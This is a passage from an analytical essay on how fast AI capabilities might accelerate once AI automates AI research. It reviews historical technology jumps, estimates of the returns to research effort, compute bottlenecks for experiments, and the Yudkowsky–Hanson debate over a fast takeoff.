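The estimate can still show how strong the other evidence has to be. Suppose someone starts from 4.6% and now thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2036. To justify the change, the AI progress they have seen must be about 21 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Nobody can calculate that ratio, because there are no earlier AGI projects to count. But a large ratio is reasonable, because AI systems that do a week's work and help to build their successors seem much more likely to appear ten years before AGI than a century before it. Being 99% sure of AGI by 2036 would require a ratio of about 2,000,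 which is much harder to defend.

### How often technology jumps

Past inventions can also help us estimate how often technology improves suddenly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 technological trends. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend the progress came. For example, if a quantity had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now 800, it has made 100 years' progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. The investigation counted jumps of at least 10 years, called those of at least 100 years large, and called a jump robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

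They found 88 jumps of at least 10 years, 39 of them large. Many came from patchy data, and only 14 were both large and robust. These 14 occurred in 12 of the 38 trends and came from ten events:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War
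- the first intercontinental missiles
- nuclear weapons
- a superconductor that worked at a much higher temperature than earlier ones

On average, a trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They began with around ninety suggestions, many from people they had asked for examples of sudden progress (AI Impacts, 2019). The two AI trends in the study had no jump of even ten years' progress. Chess ratings rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and the image-recognition network AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

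*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how gradual progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes became faster every year after 1903, but they didn't improve the record time for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. That crossing was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner's. AI could similarly improve gradually but become useful suddenly. A system that can do almost all of a researcher's job may still need the researcher, and a slight improvement may remove that need.

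The apparent size of some jumps also depends on how the forecaster extends the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the sizes of British warships fitted a curve that accelerated towards infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

### Why jumps are only indirect evidence about takeoff

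The absence of such jumps would not rule out a fast takeoff. The study measured jumps by how many years of progress at the earlier rate they represented, which is a very high standard in a field that already moves quickly. METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so ten years of progress at that rate is 33 doublings, or a roughly ten-billion-fold increase. A model that suddenly raised the horizon from a week to two months would be less than a year ahead of the trend. AI Impacts would not have counted that as a jump, though such a model could change AI research profoundly.

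A large jump doesn't have to lead to further rapid progress, either. After the Egyptians built their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, and apparently nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. Still, jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace found sharp changes in the rate in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace warned that this was a quick observation that needed checking.

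A software intelligence explosion also requires AI systems to help build better AI systems, and these examples mostly lack that kind of feedback. A faster aeroplane, for example, did little to speed up aircraft research. We therefore can't tell from a count of past jumps whether progress would accelerate once AI systems improve their own successors.

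## How fast AI research gets harder

Economists measure how quickly a technology is becoming harder to improve by comparing its progress with the growth of the research behind it. Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues did this for the American economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed the data and found that productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research input grew by 5.15%. Over the whole period, research input rose about 27-fold and productivity only about 2.5-fold. Bloom and his colleagues found the same pattern in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where it took more and more researchers to keep progress at the same rate.

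Dividing 1.41 by 5.15 gives 0.27, so each doubling of research effort brought roughly a quarter of a doubling in productivity. This ratio is called the returns to research effort, or *r*. It is the closest anyone has come to measuring how hard further progress is. For AI, the most important question is whether *r* is above or below 1, because AI systems can increase the research effort themselves.

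### When improvement pays for itself

Most estimates of *r* use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

In AI research, *A* is the quality of the software, usually how much useful work it does per unit of compute, and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

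$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

As *A* rises, the first factor falls, so growth slows unless research labour increases. For growth to stay constant, *E*<sup>λ</sup> has to rise as fast as *A*<sup>β</sup>. This happens when λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software quality, so

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of } A}{\text{growth rate of } E}$$

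In most fields, better technology does not produce more researchers. Chan and colleagues consider what would happen if AI did all AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. Software that was twice as efficient would let the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so *E* would be proportional to *A*. Replacing *E* with *kA* in the equation gives a growth rate of

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

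where *c* is a constant, *k*<sup>λ</sup>. If λ is greater than β, *r* is above 1 and growth speeds up as the software improves, because each improvement adds more than enough researchers to make up for the greater difficulty of the next one. If *r* is exactly 1, growth stays constant. If it is below 1, growth slows.

This equation also quantifies Bostrom's recalcitrance. When λ = 1, the rate of improvement is *E* divided by *A*<sup>β−1</sup>, so *A*<sup>β−1</sup> is the recalcitrance. Benthall's case of constant recalcitrance corresponds to β = 1 and *r* = 1, while recalcitrance that rises in proportion to intelligence corresponds to β = 2 and *r* = ½. Knowing *r* would show which case is closer to the truth, provided ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate as before.

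### Two cases

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three fields of AI. These values make *r* about 1.39. Chan and colleagues also assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, the recent rate for training efficiency. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or 1.31, so the next one takes 76% as long.

The table compares this with *r* = 0.83, an estimate from computer chess, with β still at 1.01. In both cases, nine doublings make the software 512 times as good.

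| | *r* = 1.39 | *r* = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| λ − β | 0.39 | −0.17 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | 0.76 | 1.13 |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Ninth doubling | 2 weeks | 12 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 68 months |
| Final growth rate, compared with the first | 11 times | about a third |

Both columns start from today's pace, although full automation would add a huge number of researchers at once. If this made progress ten times as fast from the start, the nine doublings would take less than seven months even with *r* at 0.83. An *r* below 1 means progress eventually slows, but it could still be very fast for a while.

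The value of 1.40 for λ is hard to believe. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, and a thousand times as many would make it about 16,000 times as fast. Ord, Tadepalli, and Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) all limit λ to 1 or less, because researchers who work at the same time tend to get in one another's way. The estimates that Chan and colleagues averaged come from a 2025 Epoch AI essay by Ho and Whitfill, who themselves call earlier estimates unrealistic for having an exponent above 1.

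Lowering λ slows the acceleration even if *r* stays the same, because its speed depends on the difference between λ and β. With *r* at 1.39 and λ at 1, growth takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast. With λ at 0.5, it takes about 44 months, and the software has to become about 14 million times as good. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and software that has to improve this much is more likely to reach those limits before growth becomes ten times as fast.

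### Where the estimates come from

Bloom and his colleagues got *r* = 0.32 for the American economy by assuming that λ = 1. Erdil and colleagues fitted λ and β separately and got *r* = 0.25, but they found that they could hardly separate the effects of the two exponents with this data. Research input and productivity both rose smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data contained about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent years would. The data did not even rule out λ = 0, which would mean that research had no effect on productivity. There are good reasons to think that research does have an effect, but they come from outside this data.

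Chess programs provide better data because their developers test every version. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a free chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They converted gains in its Elo rating into savings in compute, counting about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency, and estimated *r* at 0.83. That estimate is below 1, though its uncertainty interval extends above 1. Of the software studies, this one measured improvement most carefully, but a chess program is narrow software, and its returns may not be typical of AI research.

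For AI itself, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compared how fast software had improved in several fields with growth in the number of researchers, and concluded that *r* was probably above 1. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later used a central estimate of 1.2, based on computer vision.

Ho and Whitfill tried two methods. They first measured research effort by the number of papers published each year on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They then used OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Its compute had grown at a rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, in the continuous rates that economists use, where 0.69 means doubling every year. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and assumed that algorithms had improved at a rate of 1.1:

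$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

| Source | Field | Central estimate | Interval | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | US economy | 0.32 | none given | Research spending divided by wages |
| Erdil and colleagues | US economy | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 | Same data |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Work on Stockfish |
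| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | none given | 1–4 | Number of researchers |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Growth in research input |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Papers |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | above 1 | 0.38–2.71 | Papers |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Papers |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI | 0.96 | none given | Staff and compute |
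| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Staff at leading laboratories |

(The intervals for Ho and Whitfill are 90% intervals. Those for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals.)

Most of the central estimates for AI are above 1, which is some evidence that progress would accelerate. But most of the intervals include 1, and the only one entirely above 1 comes from an estimate that uses the number of papers as a crude measure of effort. The estimates are also not fully independent, because several reuse the same figures for how fast algorithms have improved.

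### Why the estimates could be wrong

Compute grew rapidly during the years these studies cover, so some of the progress they attribute to research may have depended on larger computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only 2.6-fold of it was independent of scale. In a software intelligence explosion, compute would stop growing, and gains that depended on its growth might stop too, which would make the true *r* lower than estimated.

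Counts of papers and authors can also miss research that a field draws on. Language models use residual connections, which help signals pass through many layers of a network, but a count of language papers leaves out the work that produced them, which came largely from computer vision. Whether this makes the estimate of *r* too high or too low depends on how fast the missing work grew. Ho and Whitfill think that academic research probably grew more slowly than research at the companies. If so, including it would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise their estimate of *r* based on OpenAI.

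Most studies of AI also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. They measure the compute needed to train a system to a given standard, but the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to operate each one. Better training methods may produce cleverer researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues have to assume that these gains have the same effect as a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. If one brilliant researcher can do things that no number of mediocre ones could, the equation underestimates the effect of better training.

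Finally, most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. Ho and Whitfill also had only one average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume that progress was steady, although the arrival of models that reason at length may have sped it up. Correcting for these omissions could raise *r*, but nobody knows whether the biases cancel out.

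### Two conditions instead of one

The equation treats a cheaper system and a more capable one as the same kind of improvement. Tadepalli objects that this makes more researchers a perfect substitute for more talented ones. The equation implies, for example, that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

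Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, written α. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. People have to do the remaining tasks. Even with unlimited compute, total research can't exceed

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where *L* is the number of human researchers and σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If σ is 0, it can't at all, and AI that did 90% of the tasks could raise research output at most tenfold. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. In either case, making the AI cheaper eventually stops helping unless it also learns to do more of the tasks.

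Growth slows for a different reason if AI learns new tasks but needs as much compute to run as before. The company has to spread the same compute over more work, so the number of automated researchers stays the same while new ideas become harder to find.

An explosion therefore requires both of these returns to be above 1:

$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} \qquad\qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}$$

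When the general level of technology, *A*, rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks left to people falls by μ%. In the long run, the smaller of η and μ determines whether progress accelerates.

Tadepalli notes that the technology level "has no natural units", the same problem Ord raised about scales of intelligence. If one researcher measures it by *A* and another by *A*<sup>2</sup>, the second will find values of β, η and μ half as large. But the factor of one half cancels in both formulas, so the two will agree about the returns. That makes returns easier to estimate than a level of intelligence, as long as the researchers can measure the growth of efficiency, capability and labour.

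Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, which are continuous rates of 0.92 and 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an efficiency return of 1.07, meaning that each doubling of research effort would make AI about 2.1 times as efficient. That is barely more than the doubling needed to keep progress going.

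There is no public list of which research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli measures capability using METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli then estimates how much of the work consists of long tasks, using the lengths of METR's tasks, and infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. This gives a capability return of 3.45.

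That high figure depends on the 60% estimate, which comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours. If the fit includes every task longer than one hour, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining work, and the capability return falls to about 1.4. METR's tasks may also differ from the work of an AI laboratory, much of which has no automatic test of success.

To see how much such uncertainties matter, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each of six inputs at random from a plausible range.

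| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

In 37% of the draws only capability met its condition, in 7% only efficiency did, and in another 7% neither did. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, so it is the more likely obstacle.

The 49% is the share of draws that met both conditions, and it depends on the ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that it "is not the probability" of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out obstacles that could prevent an explosion, especially the compute that researchers need for experiments. It also leaves out the possibility that AI will take over every research task, or become much better than people at choosing what to study, either of which could make an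 explosion more likely.

The model is more useful for showing which measurement matters most. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how the inputs combine. When the draws are ranked by their rate of efficiency progress, both conditions hold in 85% of the fastest fifth and in none of the slowest fifth.

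This input is also poorly measured. Tadepalli combined four estimates, giving half the weight to one based on the falling cost of running AI that achieves a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The table shows the efficiency return under each estimate.

| Evidence | Growth rate of efficiency | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running AI, 2024–2025 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
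| Training of language models, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training of vision models | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The first estimate measures the right kind of efficiency, but only for a small number of openly available models over about a year and a half. The last estimate is so low because it excludes all gains that depend on larger training runs. Whether it belongs in the average depends on what would happen to those gains if compute stopped growing, which no one has observed. A 6% cut in the central efficiency return would bring it down to 1, so the differences between these estimates are easily large enough to change the result.

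### Whether experiments would run short of compute

Automated researchers would need compute to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the compute used for experiments from that used to run AI researchers and to train new models. A shortage of any of these could weaken the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Human labour could also run short if AI can do only part of the research.

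How much a shortage of experiments matters depends on whether more thinking can replace them. Researchers might choose their experiments more carefully and learn as much from fewer. But if every new idea needs a large test, extra researchers will end up waiting for computers. Whitfill and Wu work out the condition for an explosion in three cases, which in the notation used here are:

| If compute stays fixed | Condition for an explosion |
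|---|---|
| Labour can readily replace experiments | *r* > 1 |
| Labour can replace them, but with steadily less benefit | (1 − γ)*r* > 1 |
| Labour cannot make up for a lack of experiments | β < 0 |

Here γ is the share of research effort that depends on compute. Ho and Whitfill put it at about two-thirds, so in the middle case *r* would have to be above 3. None of their central estimates is that high. The condition in the last row means ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible because it would allow an explosion even with a fixed number of human researchers.

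They tried to find out which case is right from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, when wages rose and compute became much cheaper. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond to these changes by buying a lot more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution measures this response as the percentage increase in compute per employee when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1, and complements if it is below 1, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

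Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted all research compute equally, which would remove the bottleneck. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Those models had grown so quickly that the cost of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, even though compute had become cheaper. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

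The two results lead to opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments a company can run constant from year to year, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The first estimate is also doubtful, because if it were correct, allowing for the size of the largest models should not have changed it so much.

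METR found that speed doubled at Anthropic without faster growth in compute, which is evidence against an elasticity of zero. But scarce compute might matter much more at the speeds an explosion would involve.

Eth and Davidson suggest that better algorithms could relieve the shortage of compute by reducing how much each experiment needs. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this fails if researchers have to test their ideas on AI models as advanced as the best ones. An algorithm that makes experiments ten times as efficient also makes the best AI models ten times as powerful for the same compute, so researchers can still run only as many tests as before. To run more, they have to get better at predicting from small experiments what will work in large ones. If experiments a thousandth of the size are good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. But these predictions have to keep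 improving, because a fixed thousandfold advantage makes research faster without changing whether it accelerates.

Even a firm bottleneck can allow a large speedup before it takes effect. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses an intermediate case, with an elasticity of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. A year's progress would take less than two weeks, but going faster would require more compute. The post also quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly research depends on experiments.

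### How quickly the loop can turn

The equation also puts no limit on how much research people or machines can do at the same time, and no estimate of *r* can correct this. It implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, though in reality they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists tested the equation on fields where effort and productivity grew by a few percent a year, so nobody knows how well it works when the number of researchers grows a thousandfold.

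The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the quality of the software at any moment limits how much extra research can help. Even a huge increase in researchers then speeds up progress only up to that limit, which rises as the software improves. This version is more realistic but, as Ho and Whitfill point out, harder to estimate. The existing data come from periods when research effort grew much more slowly, so they are little help in estimating the limit.

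Ord also points out that an AI system has to finish improving its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time needed for each round of improvement the generation time, and shows that it can matter more than the size of each improvement.

Take an example from Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that automated researchers would take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster machines, they would make the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on. Since

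$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots = 4$$

the speed would become infinite after four years. Now suppose that no generation can take less than three months, about the length of a long training run today. The first four doublings take 45 months and the fifth takes three more, so after four years the computers are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. From then on their speed grows 16-fold a year.

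The result would be similar if each generation brought a much larger improvement. As long as there is some minimum generation time, only a finite number of generations can occur before any given date, so progress can't become infinite by then. Ord proves that infinite progress by a fixed date requires generation times to shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, and improvements to add up without limit. The equation used to estimate *r* leaves out the requirement on generation times because it treats improvement as continuous, as though every small gain went straight back into research.

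This doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion in the broader sense. Ord thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while automation shortens the generation time, then settle at a much faster exponential rate, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit. Changes to the software around a model might take seconds, while a new method of making chips takes decades. Chan and colleagues mention that developers could avoid some long training runs by improving the same model repeatedly, but it is unclear how far this can go.

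Ord also points out that even an accurate value of *r* would describe only the range of progress that researchers have already covered. (Ord defines *r* differently, as 1 + λ − β, but it is above 1 in exactly the same cases.) Returns could be above 1 today and fall later, or be below 1 today and rise when AI takes over more of the work. The outcome depends on how returns change over the whole range, which no finite set of past measurements can establish without assumptions about what comes next. Small errors also matter when the estimates are as close to 1 as Tadepalli's.

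### Measurements that would help

Better experiments could still narrow the range considerably. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. Suppose λ is 1 and one team gets ten times as much compute as another of the same size and ability. If research depends on compute to the extent Ho and Whitfill estimate, the team with more compute should make progress about 4.6 times as fast (10<sup>2/3</sup>). If compute is the only constraint, the difference should be closer to tenfold. If the teams can replace experiments with careful thought, the difference should be small. Random allocation matters because companies normally give more compute to their most promising projects, which makes it hard to tell whether the progress came from the compute or the project.

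Researchers could also develop new algorithms with small training runs and check how many still work in large ones. If most do, a shortage of compute is less of an obstacle. Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much progress has come from better data, since data may be harder for AI to improve than algorithms. But only a few companies can afford to test ideas at the size of the largest models, and an experiment on today's teams can't reproduce a workforce of millions of automated researchers.

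AI developers already have some of the most useful figures. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they split research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, and Ord suggests they report their generation times. Tadepalli's results suggest that another useful figure is the cost of running the best models at a fixed level of performance, which outsiders have so far had to infer from the prices of freely available models.

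## What ignorance of the difficulty implies for fast takeoff

Nobody has measured how hard it will be to improve AI beyond human level, and some people conclude that nobody should be confident of a fast takeoff. Their argument has three premises:

1. A fast takeoff will happen only if improvement beyond human level is easy relative to the effort available.
2. No measure shows that it will be.
3. Without such a measure, nobody has good reason to be confident that it will be.

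A fast takeoff requires, almost by definition, that improvement be easy relative to the effort put into it, since the time a job takes is the work it requires divided by the effort that goes into it. The amount of work could still be enormous. If a company runs the equivalent of a million top researchers for six months, and their labour simply adds up, they do 500,000 researcher-years of work. A forecaster who expects a takeoff within six months needs to know only that it takes less work than this, not exactly how much.

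Yudkowsky (2013), one of the best-known believers in fast takeoff, accepted that no measure shows even this much. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* explains what a good measure would look like using the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reactor was a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, and its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. When *k* is above 1, the reaction grows by itself. Fermi had calculated that *k* would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks.

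When Fermi's reactor ran, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the nearest equivalent of *k* is the returns to research effort, *r*, and estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard a general AI would be to improve, and he did not expect calculations as precise as Fermi's.

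The argument's weak point is its claim that confidence requires measurement. People have good reason to be confident of many things they have never measured, because they have indirect evidence. The argument also does not apply to someone who gives fast takeoff a one-in-three chance, since that person isn't confident.

### Slow forecasts need an estimate too

Anyone confident that takeoff will be slow has to believe that improvement will be hard, even for a huge automated workforce. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that the more compute and AI agents a developer uses, the more of their work will be lost to friction and repetition. The essay draws on Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the argument that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. This may well be right, but friction prevents a fast takeoff only if it wastes nearly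 all the extra effort, because a million automated researchers who wasted 99% of their work would still achieve as much as 10,000 efficient ones.

Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, compares machine intelligence with computing power, which grew roughly ten-billion-fold in several decades without fundamentally changing human life. This comparison is a good reason to expect new abilities to change society more slowly than they improve, but it is not evidence that the abilities themselves will improve slowly.

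If people don't know how hard improvement will be, their forecasts should cover a wide range. Davidson once estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. *the ai explosion might never happen* reports a median of 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The top of that interval is nearly 16 times the bottom, and the estimate stops at about human level, before the part of takeoff that people know least about.

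### How the range determines the answer

A simple calculation shows why ignorance alone can't tell us how likely a fast takeoff is. Let *x* be the work needed to get from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, divided by all the work it took to reach human level. If *x* is 1, the remaining work is as much as all the work before it. Suppose that *x* lies somewhere between *a* and *b*, and that each power of ten in this range is equally likely. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. The chance that *x* is less than some value *m* within the range is

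$$P(x < m) = \frac{\log(m/a)}{\log(b/a)}$$

If the ratio of remaining work to work already done is between 0.01 and 100, and each order of magnitude is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that less work remains than people have already done, because two of the four orders of magnitude are below 1. If the range extends to a million, only two of the eight are below 1, and the chance falls to 25%.

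| Range of *x* | Chance that *x* is below 1 | Median of *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 to 100 | 75% | 0.01 |
| 0.01 to 100 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.01 to 1,000,000 | 25% | 100 |

The forecaster knows the same things about AI in every row, so the results differ only because of the range chosen. Giving each power of ten equal odds is also a choice. If every value from 0.01 to 100 were equally likely instead, the chance that *x* is below 1 would be only about 1%.

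A larger workforce makes a fast takeoff more likely whichever range is right. If automated researchers could do ten times as much work in a year as people had done in the whole history of AI, the chance that they would finish within a year is 75% with the range up to 100 and 37.5% with the range up to a million. But the two forecasters would still disagree, even after an early failure. If the researchers did as much work as it took to reach human level and hadn't finished, the chance that the total is less than ten times that amount would be 50% with the range up to 100 and 17% with the range up to a million.

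### Evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky thought that indirect evidence could narrow the range enough to favour a fast takeoff. He framed the problem as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. In the most pessimistic case he considered, each gain in performance takes exponentially more computing. Engineers could then build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million copies would achieve only slightly more than one, and life would go on much as before.

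Yudkowsky's main evidence against this is the history of our ancestors. If each gain in intelligence had taken exponentially more work than the last, the later stages of human evolution should have been far slower than the earlier ones. *Australopithecus* appeared about four million years ago, *Homo erectus* about two million and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000. The second stage therefore took no longer than the first, although its results were at least as impressive. Yudkowsky called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", but thought a fuller analysis led to roughly the same conclusion.

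He also argued that people who judge by human history will underestimate what a machine could do. People invented farming, science and computers, but could not use the gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to get more hardware, faster processing and better algorithms, so its abilities should grow much faster than ours did.

These arguments count against the extreme case in which intelligence stops improving just above the human level, but they are much less useful for estimating how fast it would improve. We have no scale for comparing the step to *Homo erectus* with the step to *Homo sapiens*, and much of what our species has achieved came from language and accumulated knowledge, hundreds of thousands of years after our brains reached their present size. One of the two stages may also have depended on a rare accident, in which case we can infer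 little from its length about how hard it was. And being able to improve one's own brain helps only if the improvements are not too hard to find.

*Foom & Doom 1* makes a different case for fast takeoff, arguing that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet. It uses the human brain as proof that such a core can exist. Whoever finds it could suddenly have a far more powerful AI that needs much less compute. This forecast depends less on *r* than most, because the estimates of *r* come from existing methods and a new one could make them irrelevant. But it depends heavily on intelligence being simple, and the brain shows only that a design exists. That design might have a great many parts that all have to work together.

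### Many small insights

Hanson takes the opposite view of how intelligence works. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that progress is the sum of many small insights, and that capable systems owe more to accumulated knowledge than to brilliant design. If so, no single machine or small team could pull far ahead, because it would have to reproduce what millions of people had contributed. Yudkowsky summarizes Hanson's view as saying that each AI would contribute only a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, though he notes that Hanson has not confirmed this summary.

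The history of language models fits Hanson's picture fairly well, since their abilities have come from many improvements in methods, data and hardware. But finding many small insights takes a long time only if few researchers are looking. A company with millions of automated researchers might find them quickly, and would no longer resemble a small team. Hanson also expected growth to be fast by ordinary standards. Yudkowsky cites Hanson's 1998 prediction that the world economy would eventually double in somewhere between a month and a year. At the faster rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether one project would get far ahead of the rest of the world.

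Brian Tomasik, a former Microsoft software engineer, made a similar argument from experience. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, he argued that real software comes from long, piecemeal work, and that people who have built commercial systems tend to expect a slow takeoff. A large program has an enormous number of parts, and even a small change can take a lot of testing and repair. A self-improving AI would also be a large program, so it should face the same delays.

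AI has since removed some of these delays. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) says Anthropic reported in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company added to its software. Yet METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has only about doubled in speed. Tomasik was therefore right that writing code is a small part of what makes software slow to improve. It is less clear how long the delays will last, because AI has also started to do the testing and repair.

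### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad gives the most detailed argument that believers in an intelligence explosion have not met their burden of proof. They claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth is too slow for this. A quantity that grows by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years takes twenty. Many believers therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date. In one of Bostrom's examples, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has increased a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

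Such growth rarely lasts. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the world's population and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and Thorstad cites a projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

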